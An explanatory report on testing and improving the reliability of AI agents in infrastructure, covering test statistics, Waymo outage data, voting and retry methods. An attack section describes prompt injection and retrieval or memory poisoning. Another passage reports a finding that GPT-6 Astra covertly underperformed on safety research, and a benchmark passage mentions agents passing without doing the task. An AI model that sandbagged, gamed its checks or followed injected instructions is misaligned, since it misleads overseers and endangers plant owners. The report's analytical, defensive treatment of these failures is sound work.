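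Such a system can fail quickly when requests surge. Suppose 800 cars each need help once in eight hours, and each request takes a worker one minute. Two people can handle the resulting 100 requests an hour. If a power cut means each car needs help six times an hour, workers receive 4,800 requests an hour. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, and 70 people could answer 4,200 requests an hour. The queue would grow by 600 requests an hour, so after one hour a new request would wait more than eight minutes.

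Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is probably right, and it means testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem. Some taxis also blocked others. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, workers may have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

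*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, so they no longer need to request human confirmation at dark signals. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check at junctions where the software is unsure. A grid operator would face a similar choice if a storm made agents at 20 substations request approval from one control room in the same minute. The control room would need enough staff to handle all those requests at once, even though they would have little to do on most days.

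### Changes after testing

Test results can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed.

Updates to the model become riskier as reliability rises. Suppose an update removes 90% of an agent's old failures but breaks one action in 10,000 that used to work. If the agent failed 1% of the time before the update, it now fails 0.11% of the time, a gain of nearly one nine of reliability. The same update would make an agent that failed 0.01% of the time slightly worse, raising its failure rate to 0.011%.

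An owner can reduce the problem by freezing the model version and retesting whenever a tool changes. But pumps wear, staff rewrite procedures, and new housing shifts the demand for water, so the frozen model's operational profile gradually changes. Freezing also keeps out improvements, including better handling of rare situations. An agent that learns from its work can't be frozen, so Pan and colleagues want engineers to treat each change it retains as a new version that needs fresh approval.

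### Agents that can't tell when they are about to fail

An agent could avoid many of these failures by handing the job to a person in time, but it would need some sign that it is about to fail. Current agents' stated confidence often separates successes from failures little better than chance.

Suppose an agent hands over the 5% of actions in which it is least confident. If its confidence is unrelated to success, those actions contain only 5% of its failures, and the owner gains about 0.02 of a nine. To gain a full nine, those actions would have to contain 90% of the failures.

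The rarer failures become, the harder it is to give useful warnings. Suppose an agent fails one time in 10,000, and a warning signal catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of correct actions. A person reviewing the warnings would receive about 110 false ones for every real one, and would probably start approving flagged actions without looking.

The best counter-argument is that models contain better warning signs than the confidence they state. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, to pick out the false statements among those that two models had both accepted. The detector scored 0.82 on familiar subjects, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. The signal is therefore real, but it is weaker on unfamiliar material, where an owner would need it most.

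One way to find errors without an answer key is to present a model with a statement and its opposite, such as "the valve is open" and "the valve is closed". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. It can't catch a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

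### Attackers and failures that are not accidents

An average failure rate predicts how often an agent will fail only if situations arise with their usual frequency, and attackers can choose the situation. Suppose an agent responds correctly to five nines (99.999%) of the messages it might receive. An attacker who finds a message that makes it fail can send that message every day. The agent could then fail daily, even though the five nines figure is still accurate for ordinary use.

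Prompt injection is the best-known attack on agents. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a maintenance note, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, and at least one of 1,000 is almost certain to. An attack success rate reported by a supplier therefore means little unless the supplier also states how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

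Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted documents for an agent to retrieve, or corrupted its memory only by sending it queries. Either method can steer the agent's actions after the attacker is no longer involved. An attack that works on one copy of a model would probably work on the others, so an attacker could create a common-cause failure at many plants.

The Princeton scores don't cover deliberate attacks, because Rabanser and colleagues studied only natural variation and accidental faults. An owner can make attacks much harder by giving the agent only sensor readings and commands in a fixed format. But the agent then loses the manuals, messages and search results that make a language model more useful than an older controller.

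An agent can also fail without an accident or an attack. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. It completed about 10% of graded items, compared with 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. An owner can't treat such failures as random, because their rate depends on how the model interprets the task, and a test may present the task differently from real work.

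### Which causes should better models reduce?

Better general capability should probably help with the six causes in this order, from most to least:

1. Rare situations should cause far fewer failures, because a model with broad knowledge can often work out what to do in a flood or power cut that its developers never tested.
2. Shared failures should fall as each model makes fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.
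3. Drift should cause fewer failures when a tool or data format changes, since better models adapt more easily. Owners will still have to retest after every update, and faster progress means more updates.
4. Poor warning of failure has hardly responded to capability so far. Princeton University's signatories found no improvement in discrimination on open-ended tasks over 18 months in which accuracy rose steadily.
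5. Attacks may succeed less often against better models, but attackers can use better models too, and they need only one attempt to work.
6. Failures that are not accidents could become more common. OpenAI found essentially no gap between safety and capabilities work in the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap in GPT-6 Astra grew during reinforcement learning.

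## How much testing would show that an agent meets the bar?

An operator relying on testing alone needs about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure to show 99.9% reliability (three nines), and about 300,000 to show 99.999% (five nines). A well-funded operator could afford even 300,000 trials in a simulator. It is much harder to make sure that the trials resemble the plant's real work, that someone scores them correctly, and that the tested version is still in use when the test ends.

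### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each trial independently with probability *p*. It passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long clean run would take a lot of luck if *p* were large, so testers usually rule out any *p* that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The logarithm of the left side is close to −*np* when *p* is small, and the logarithm of the right side is about −3, so the limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

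If the agent fails once, the tester instead finds the *p* at which the chance of at most one failure is 5%, and the 3 becomes 4.74. The table assumes that each trial takes an hour and costs $10 for the model and the simulator, but both figures are invented.

| | Three nines | Four nines | Five nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with no failures | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Trials with one failure | 4,700 | 47,000 | 474,000 |
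| Time for a clean run, one trial at a time | 125 days | 3.4 years | 34 years |
| Time for a clean run, 100 copies at once | 30 hours | 12.5 days | 125 days |
| Cost of a clean run | $30,000 | $300,000 | $3 million |

Tests on one physical pump would take the times shown in the third row. At ten minutes per result, marking the five-nines test would take one person another 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work.

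An agent has to be much better than the bar to pass reliably. One that fails half as often as the bar permits has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. An agent with six nines has a 74% chance of passing that test, and a 92% chance of completing 474,000 trials with at most one failure. Testers have to choose between these tests beforehand. If they plan for 300,000 trials and extend the test to 474,000 only after seeing one failure, an agent exactly at the bar passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

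### Updates that restart the count

A supplier that replaces its model every three months would withdraw the tested version before 100 copies could finish the five-nines test. A thousand copies would finish in under two weeks, but the owner would have to pay another $3 million to test each update.

Repairing software can invalidate the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount. In their view, the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time and see no failure caused by the fix.

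An update doesn't always reset the count of trials to zero. If it changes only the wording of a report, an engineer may be able to show that it can't affect the valves. But retraining a language model can change any of its behaviour, and nobody can trace which old results still hold. Freezing the version lets the count continue, though the old trials slowly become less relevant as the plant changes.

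### The classic limits

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. They assumed a constant failure rate and judged the software only by its outputs.

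Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten testing enough. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers removed one bug and 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's target is far stricter than the Princeton range. An agent that does one task an hour at five nines fails on average once in 100,000 hours, which they would class as "moderate reliability". Their argument therefore doesn't rule out testing for three to five nines, but it applies to the worst outcomes, such as flooding a town, for which the tolerable failure rate may be thousands of times lower.

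They also found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day, fails at exactly their target rate, and takes a tenth of a second to test each time, testers would wait an average of 1.3 years to see a failure. A language-model agent would rarely qualify. If each simulated decision took ten minutes, the average wait would be about 7,900 years. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would cut that to under ten months, but the number of trials would stay the same, and at $10 an hour per copy they would cost about $700 million.

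Littlewood and Strigini looked at what a clean record implies about the future. They assumed a constant failure rate, tests that resemble real use, and an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

An agent that has run for a year without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running a second year without failing. For a 95% chance, the owner would need 19 years without a failure. Nineteen plants could accumulate that much operating time in one year if they all ran the same version under similar conditions.

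An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the agent can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion and not from the test. In one of the paper's examples, someone tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a 50% chance that it will run for a million hours before its first failure. To make that claim, they essentially have to believe it before the test begins.

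Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand that other writers often credit to them. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much failure-free testing someone can pay for, and cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are trustworthy. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also rejects a blanket limit, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

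### 275 million miles

The best-known estimate for an AI system is for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the rule of three again, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

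That figure is a minimum, since it assumes the cars cause no deaths. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, the company would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock use it only where they expect more than 30 failures, so the criticism doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure.

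They assume that every mile carries the same risk and that the company wants proof before it sells any rides. Companies have instead collected much of the evidence after they started selling rides. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. The result is statistically clear because such crashes are common enough and the difference is large enough.

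But Waymo's figure does not settle the question about deaths, because it combines them with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement. Waymo also approves each software release separately, and the current version did not drive all of those miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found a smaller gain, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

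Infrastructure agents could collect field data much faster. A thousand waterworks whose agents each act once a minute would produce 300,000 actions in five hours. But those five hours would include almost no rare weather, and the owners would be running an unproven agent on live equipment. They could avoid that danger by having the agent only propose actions while the existing controller runs the plant. This would reveal many bad proposals, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can handle the consequences of its own actions.

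### Why benchmarks can't see the nines

If 1% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect agent scores 99% and appears to have only two nines of reliability. The Princeton study excluded 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because of errors. Testers can check each apparent failure by hand, but if 0.5% of the answers were wrong, they would have to investigate 1,500 false failures in a test of 300,000 trials.

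False passes are more dangerous than false failures because testers have less reason to look at them. If a marking program catches 80% of real failures, showing five nines takes 375,000 clean trials instead of 300,000. If it never catches a particular kind of failure, such as a skipped identity check, extra trials won't reveal it. Some agents also find ways to pass without doing the task. METR searches for such runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review the flagged runs.

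Benchmarks also contain too few tasks. An agent that passed all 26 of the sound τ-bench tasks would have shown only that it succeeds at least 89% of the time, which is less than one nine. Repeating the same tasks adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Li and colleagues ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, and 10,140 runs without a failure would support 3.5 nines if the runs were independent. But if an agent always gets the same result on the same task, the repeats add no evidence, and passing all 507 tasks would support only 2.2 nines.

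Even a large, perfectly marked benchmark could give the wrong reliability figure for a particular plant. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be far more reliable for one user than for another. In 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Similarly, a benchmark with no floods, or with a flood in every tenth task, may not predict an agent's reliability at a plant where floods occur at a different rate.

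METR publishes no 99% time horizon partly for these reasons. The short tasks needed to measure one are also harder to design and to time people on, and the choice of method could change the result considerably. METR's evaluations of about 1,000 runs take at least one to two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks down. At that pace, 300,000 runs would take 6 to 12 years.

Published benchmarks can show at most about 99% reliability (two nines), even for an agent that never fails them. A test built for one narrow job could probably show three nines today. Showing five nines would require a simulator and a scoring program that are themselves wrong less than once in 100,000 trials, and there seems to be no published example of either for a language-model agent in a plant.

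### Testing rare situations on purpose

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions happens during a storm, and the tester sets half of all trials in storms. To calculate the overall failure rate, the tester counts each failure in a storm as 0.002 of a failure and each failure outside one as about two.

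If the agent completes 3,000 storm trials without a failure, its failure rate in storms is below 0.1%. Storms affect one action in 1,000, so the agent would fail because of a storm in at most one in a million actions overall. Ordinary testing would need three million trials to include 3,000 storms. But testing storms separately doesn't reduce the work for routine actions, which still need about 300,000 trials without a failure to support 99.999% reliability.

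The result also depends on knowing how common storms are. If they account for one action in 50, the limit rises from one failure in a million to one in 50,000. Importance sampling could support five or six nines today for hazards that an owner can name, simulate and count, but none for hazards that nobody has thought of.

Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to find failures in simulation. In a simulated waterworks, the algorithm might delay a sensor reading or shut a valve, keep the changes that bring the plant closer to an accident, and search for the most likely sequence that causes one. It can find failures that random trials would almost never reach. It doesn't produce a failure rate because, by design, it tests some situations far more often than they occur. If it finds no failures, the search algorithm may just have been poor, so the method can't by itself establish how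 reliable an agent is. It is mainly useful for showing testers which situations to sample more heavily.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened

A language model that writes a safe command may still have assigned a small probability to a dangerous one. Testers with enough access to the model can calculate that probability without waiting for the dangerous command to appear.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast behaviour that a small test would miss. They calculate the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test query, take the ten highest values and extend the trend to rarer queries. The trend's expected shape comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If only one query in *n* has a probability above *p*, then −log *p* should fall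 by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose a tester calculates the probability that an agent will open a floodgate by mistake in each of 1,000 recorded plant states. The probability is above 10⁻⁶ in one state in 100 and above 10⁻⁴ in one in 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the states are ten times rarer. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, the probability will be above 10⁻²·⁷ in one state in 10,000 and above 10⁻¹·⁸ in one in 100,000. In a state that rare, the agent would open the floodgate at least about 1.7% of the time, although it may never have done so in the test.

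Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of such behaviour among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings in their main misuse test, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

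The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. It can't predict a kind of flood that is missing from the records, and the misuse tests covered only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. It works best when the failure is a single recognisable output. A 68-step repair can go wrong in too many ways for a tester to calculate the probability of failure directly.

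For one forbidden command, such forecasts could perhaps add one or two nines to the reliability a test can support, with a likely error of up to one nine either way. They can't yet do this for an agent's overall success rate, and customers of commercial models generally lack the access needed to make them.

### Prior use and safety cases

Bayesian methods let an owner combine a new test with earlier experience. Suppose an agent has taken 600,000 actions without a failure at a similar waterworks, and the owner counts each as half a trial. The record then counts as 300,000 trials and supports five nines before the agent has done anything at the new site. If the owner instead counts each action as a tenth of a trial, the record supports 4.3 nines.

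The discount is a judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are. A supplier's general record is even weaker evidence. If all ten of the supplier's previous products met the bar and the owner knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

A small doubt about a claimed failure rate can add more to the expected failure rate than the claim does. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain that people can rarely collect enough evidence to be certain of such a claim. Suppose an owner is 95% sure that an agent has five nines but sees a 5% chance that it has only three. The expected failure rate is then about six in 100,000, or 4.2 nines. Today, prior use could support a claim of three or four nines for an unchanged agent that moves between very similar sites,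 but much less for a new model.

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends making the claim explicit, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For a waterworks agent, the claim might be that a specific version, limited to a dozen commands, sets an unsafe pressure less than once in 100,000 actions. The evidence could include simulated trials, a stress-testing search for failures, records from other sites and a review of the software that limits the agent's commands.

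Pan and colleagues propose a similar "reliability case" for AI systems, which also lists the changes that would make its evidence outdated. Waymo already uses a safety case for its driverless cars. The company judges whether each software release is ready before the cars use it, and later uses crash records to check whether its approval process was sound.

Combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that adding a good development record to a long failure-free test does not raise it dramatically. Design evidence adds little for a language model, which has no written design to review. A safety case for an agent acting alone could therefore probably support three nines today, and perhaps four if the job is narrow and the field record is long. The safety case at least lets reviewers challenge the weakest step in the argument, which for most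 agents would be the assumption that the simulator behaves like the plant.

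## What research would make agents themselves more reliable?

Several lines of research aim to lower agents' failure rates. In one striking result, researchers split a puzzle into more than a million tiny steps, put each step to a vote, and got every one right with a small, cheap model. Gains have been much smaller on jobs that are harder to split.

### Training for success every time

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. The usual goal is a higher average success rate. Some methods instead aim to raise pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which encourages the model to try different approaches.

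*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most pass@*k* methods stop improving a model on problems it already solves fairly often. Suppose a model attempts a problem 20 times and training rewards the best of every five attempts. Once fewer than five attempts fail, every group of five contains a success, so the reward can't rise any further and the model could stay at an 80% success rate on that problem indefinitely.

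Infrastructure owners need agents trained to raise pass^*k*, the probability of succeeding on all *k* attempts. For a task that an agent completes 90% of the time, a small improvement raises pass^5 about 6,600 times as much as it raises pass@5, the probability of succeeding at least once in five attempts. For a task that it completes 10% of the time, a small improvement raises pass@5 about 6,600 times as much as pass^5. An agent trained only on pass^5 would therefore learn almost nothing from tasks it usually fails. Developers would probably have to train for average success first and repeatable success later.

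*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model to improve the worst share of its responses to each prompt. The user sets the size of that share when using the model, so an owner might choose a cautious setting for valve commands and an ordinary one for drafting reports.

The clearest numbers come from mathematics. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) scored two small mathematics models on the worst of their 32 answers to each problem, and found that a new training method raised the average of these scores by 6.1 and 7.8 percentage points. An agent would be harder to improve this way because each run could go wrong at any of dozens of steps.

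Training for repeatability helps most with tasks that an agent can already do sometimes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It completed 24 at least once and 12 every time. Perfect consistency on those 24 would double the number of tasks it completes reliably, but it would still fail the other 63. Further training might bring some of those within reach, since *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@*k* (the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts) neither predicts nor bounds what a model can do after more training.

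A simpler approach is to switch off randomness. A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, but at a "temperature" of zero it always picks the likeliest one. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, running three small open models three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still passed some tasks on one run and failed them on another, presumably because small differences on the screen led them to take different actions.

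### Rewarding an agent for handing over

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are training models to guess. Their argument starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers this way.

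They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty for an error is nine points at a threshold of 90% and 999 points at 99.9%, the bottom of the Princeton range. At the higher threshold, an agent that is 99% sure of a valve setting would lose nine points on average by acting, so it should hand the decision to a person.

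This scoring rule works only if the agent can tell its good decisions from its bad ones. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time but cannot tell which decisions are wrong. Under the 99.9% threshold, its best policy is to hand over every decision, which is safe but useless. Training therefore has to improve the agent's ability to recognize its bad decisions as well as its willingness to abstain. Kalai and colleagues offer proofs and a proposal for benchmarks, but they leave open whether existing models would respond correctly to such thresholds. Researchers still need to train an agent under these penalties and measure how many of its bad decisions, and how many of its good ones, it hands over.

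Models still guess often. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination score of only 0.56, barely better than guessing. Models also attempted 471 answers to questions that left out what they referred to, and they stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27. An agent with the same habit, told to "close the inlet valve" at a site with two inlet valves, would usually pick one and carry on.

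### Rephrased and unclear instructions

Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest leading models handle rephrased instructions slightly better than older ones. Developers could train a model on several wordings of each task and reward it only if it succeeds on all of them. They would have to keep some styles of wording out of training and use them for testing, or the test would show only that the model had learned the styles it was trained on.

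Some failures that look like sensitivity to wording come from ambiguous instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to say exactly what counted as success. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. They took the added details from the marking program, so the gains partly reflect giving the agent the marking criteria. But a plant owner can also write down what a finished job looks like, and this is among the improvements that take the least effort.

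Irrelevant changes in an agent's surroundings can make it less reliable even when its instructions are clear. When the same researchers made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment, the share of tasks Claude passed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

### Small steps and votes

Voting can raise reliability without changing the model. Suppose each copy of an agent gets a step right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. With three votes, the majority is right if at least two copies are right, which has the probability

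*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.9997

With five votes, at least three copies must be right:

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² = 0.99999

| Votes per step | Steps decided wrongly | Nines per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3.5 | 97.1% |
| 5 | 1 in 101,500 | 5.0 | 99.9% |

Taking five votes at each step would raise the success rate of an agent that usually fails a 100-step task to 99.9%. Errors shared between the votes would remove much of this gain, as shared errors do for backup channels.

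Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more efficient vote. Their system, MAKER, keeps asking for answers until one of them leads every other by *k* votes. If the right answer has a single rival, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If each vote is correct 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps. That error rate is nearly ten times lower than with five fixed votes, yet the system uses only 3.1 votes per step on average because it takes extra votes only when the early ones disagree.

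The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call covered one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

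Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it would have made its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average. If each move must win by three votes, the formula gives the model about a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and it did so.

The system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (fragments of words), instead of trying to repair it. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which happened more often than independent errors would explain, although one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

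By the rule of three, a million steps without an error suggest a failure rate below three in a million per step, or reliability above 5.5 nines. But the researchers completed the full puzzle only once, and the figure applies only to similar steps.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Every move had one right answer under the given strategy, so a program could compare votes exactly, and everything the model needed to know fit in a short prompt. The steps were similar and the researchers knew all the correct moves, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose *k* before starting. They acknowledge that ordinary software can solve the whole puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a language model could carry out a very long procedure.

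A waterworks has fewer of these advantages. Two agents might reasonably set a valve to 41% and 42%, and someone would have to decide whether those votes agree. Pumps and customers also affect the state of the pipes, so the next step can't rely on the model's prediction of what a command will do. Every copy might also rely on the same faulty sensor. Voting looks more promising for work with exact answers, such as checking a switching sequence against a network diagram.

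The main gap is in working out how to divide a task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a strategy and assumed that someone had already divided the task. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also had agents propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals, and they call the results promising. Nobody knows yet how many real jobs can be divided into steps small enough for a model to get right most of the time.

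### Going back after a mistake

An agent that can check whether a step worked, for example by reading the pressure after moving a valve, can try again if it failed. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) calculates the benefit for robots, assuming that each attempt at a step succeeds 85% of the time and that the robot can make up to five attempts. The success rate per step rises to 98.0% if the check is right 90% of the time, to 99.8% if it is right 99% of the time, and to 99.99% if it is always right. More attempts would barely raise the first two figures, because most of the remaining failures are ones that the check wrongly passed.

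Retrying doesn't help if the failed attempt has already changed something. *AgentRewind*, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), saves matching checkpoints of the agent's working memory and its environment. The agent can restore both to an earlier point and start again with information from the failed attempt. If only the files were restored, the agent's memory would still include changes that had been undone. Zhuang and colleagues report that *AgentRewind* had higher success rates than the methods they compared it with, across several models and on long engineering assignments.

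*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method for choosing what an agent remembers after it returns to an earlier state. The method discards whatever was true only on the abandoned path and keeps lessons that still apply. It raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. The same gain would raise the best cloud-repair score reported earlier from 64.3% to 70.9%, an improvement of less than a tenth of a nine.

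Retrying helps more when the agent learns why it failed. On the OSWorld benchmark, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave GPT-5 up to five retries. When the agent learned only that it had failed, the share of tasks it passed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 55.7%. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, the share rose to 63.2%. The simulated user had access to the marking results, and feedback that well informed is rarely available in a plant.

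Recovery research assumes that someone can restore the earlier state. An agent can undo a change to a database or a draft schedule, but it can't take back water it has released through a floodgate. This research therefore helps most with planning and software, and an agent would have to delay physical actions until after the last point where it might need to backtrack.

### Exploring in development, following a plan in use

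In their newsletter post, Rabanser and colleagues suggested that agents could try different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan once deployed. They called the idea speculative, but several teams have since built versions of it.

The usual method uses software to find the procedure that records of successful runs have in common and turn it into a program, which calls the language model only where a decision is still open. *TraceCompiler* (2026) removes retries, dead ends and repeated lookups, and links two steps only if the later one provably uses a value from the earlier one. It can also return no program. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) tested its programs on new versions of the same kinds of request. One kind needed no model calls for its procedure, and the others needed a few decisions between fixed options.

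*FlowScout* (2026) found that its workflows cut the variation in results across repeated runs by 62% compared with ReAct, a common design in which the model chooses every action as it goes. The reduction was 28% compared with AFlow, another system that generates workflows.

The plan has to be in code to have much effect. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave small models the same written plan on every run, the models did little better than without it. Repeatedly refining the plan raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 passed in all three runs from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. A model has to interpret a written plan again on each run, and its interpretation may change. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a design in which the program enforces the order of steps and the limits on them, so the model cannot skip one.

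Code also gives an infrastructure owner a written procedure that an engineer can review line by line, which a trained model does not. But a plain script is less flexible and may break when a request names a different alarm, so *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) keeps the full agent available for new problems.

That division of work could bring an owner's system within the Princeton range. If the fixed program handles 99.9% of jobs without error and the agent fails on 30% of the rest, the overall failure rate is 0.03%, or 3.5 nines. This works only if the software reliably detects jobs that its plan doesn't fit, and the agent would still be weakest in the rare situations where mistakes may do the most harm. Evidence on how well these systems detect unfamiliar jobs would help an owner more than a further reduction in variation.

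### Two research agendas

The appendix to the conference paper by Rabanser and colleagues lists open questions in eight areas, from defining failures to governing agents throughout their use. Some of the questions concern basic science, such as how errors grow over sessions lasting hours or days, whether improving one dimension of reliability damages another, and what a checkpoint must contain for an agent to resume work safely. Rabanser and colleagues also want researchers to separate failures that a retry would fix from blind spots that would make every attempt fail. Voting and retrying help only with the first kind.

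In their September 2026 survey, Pan and colleagues approach the subject from reliability engineering and put more weight on records from real use. They argue that a lack of measurement infrastructure is the main thing holding the field back. Researchers have reports of agents failing but seldom know how many hours the agents worked or how many tool calls they made, so they can't calculate a failure rate.

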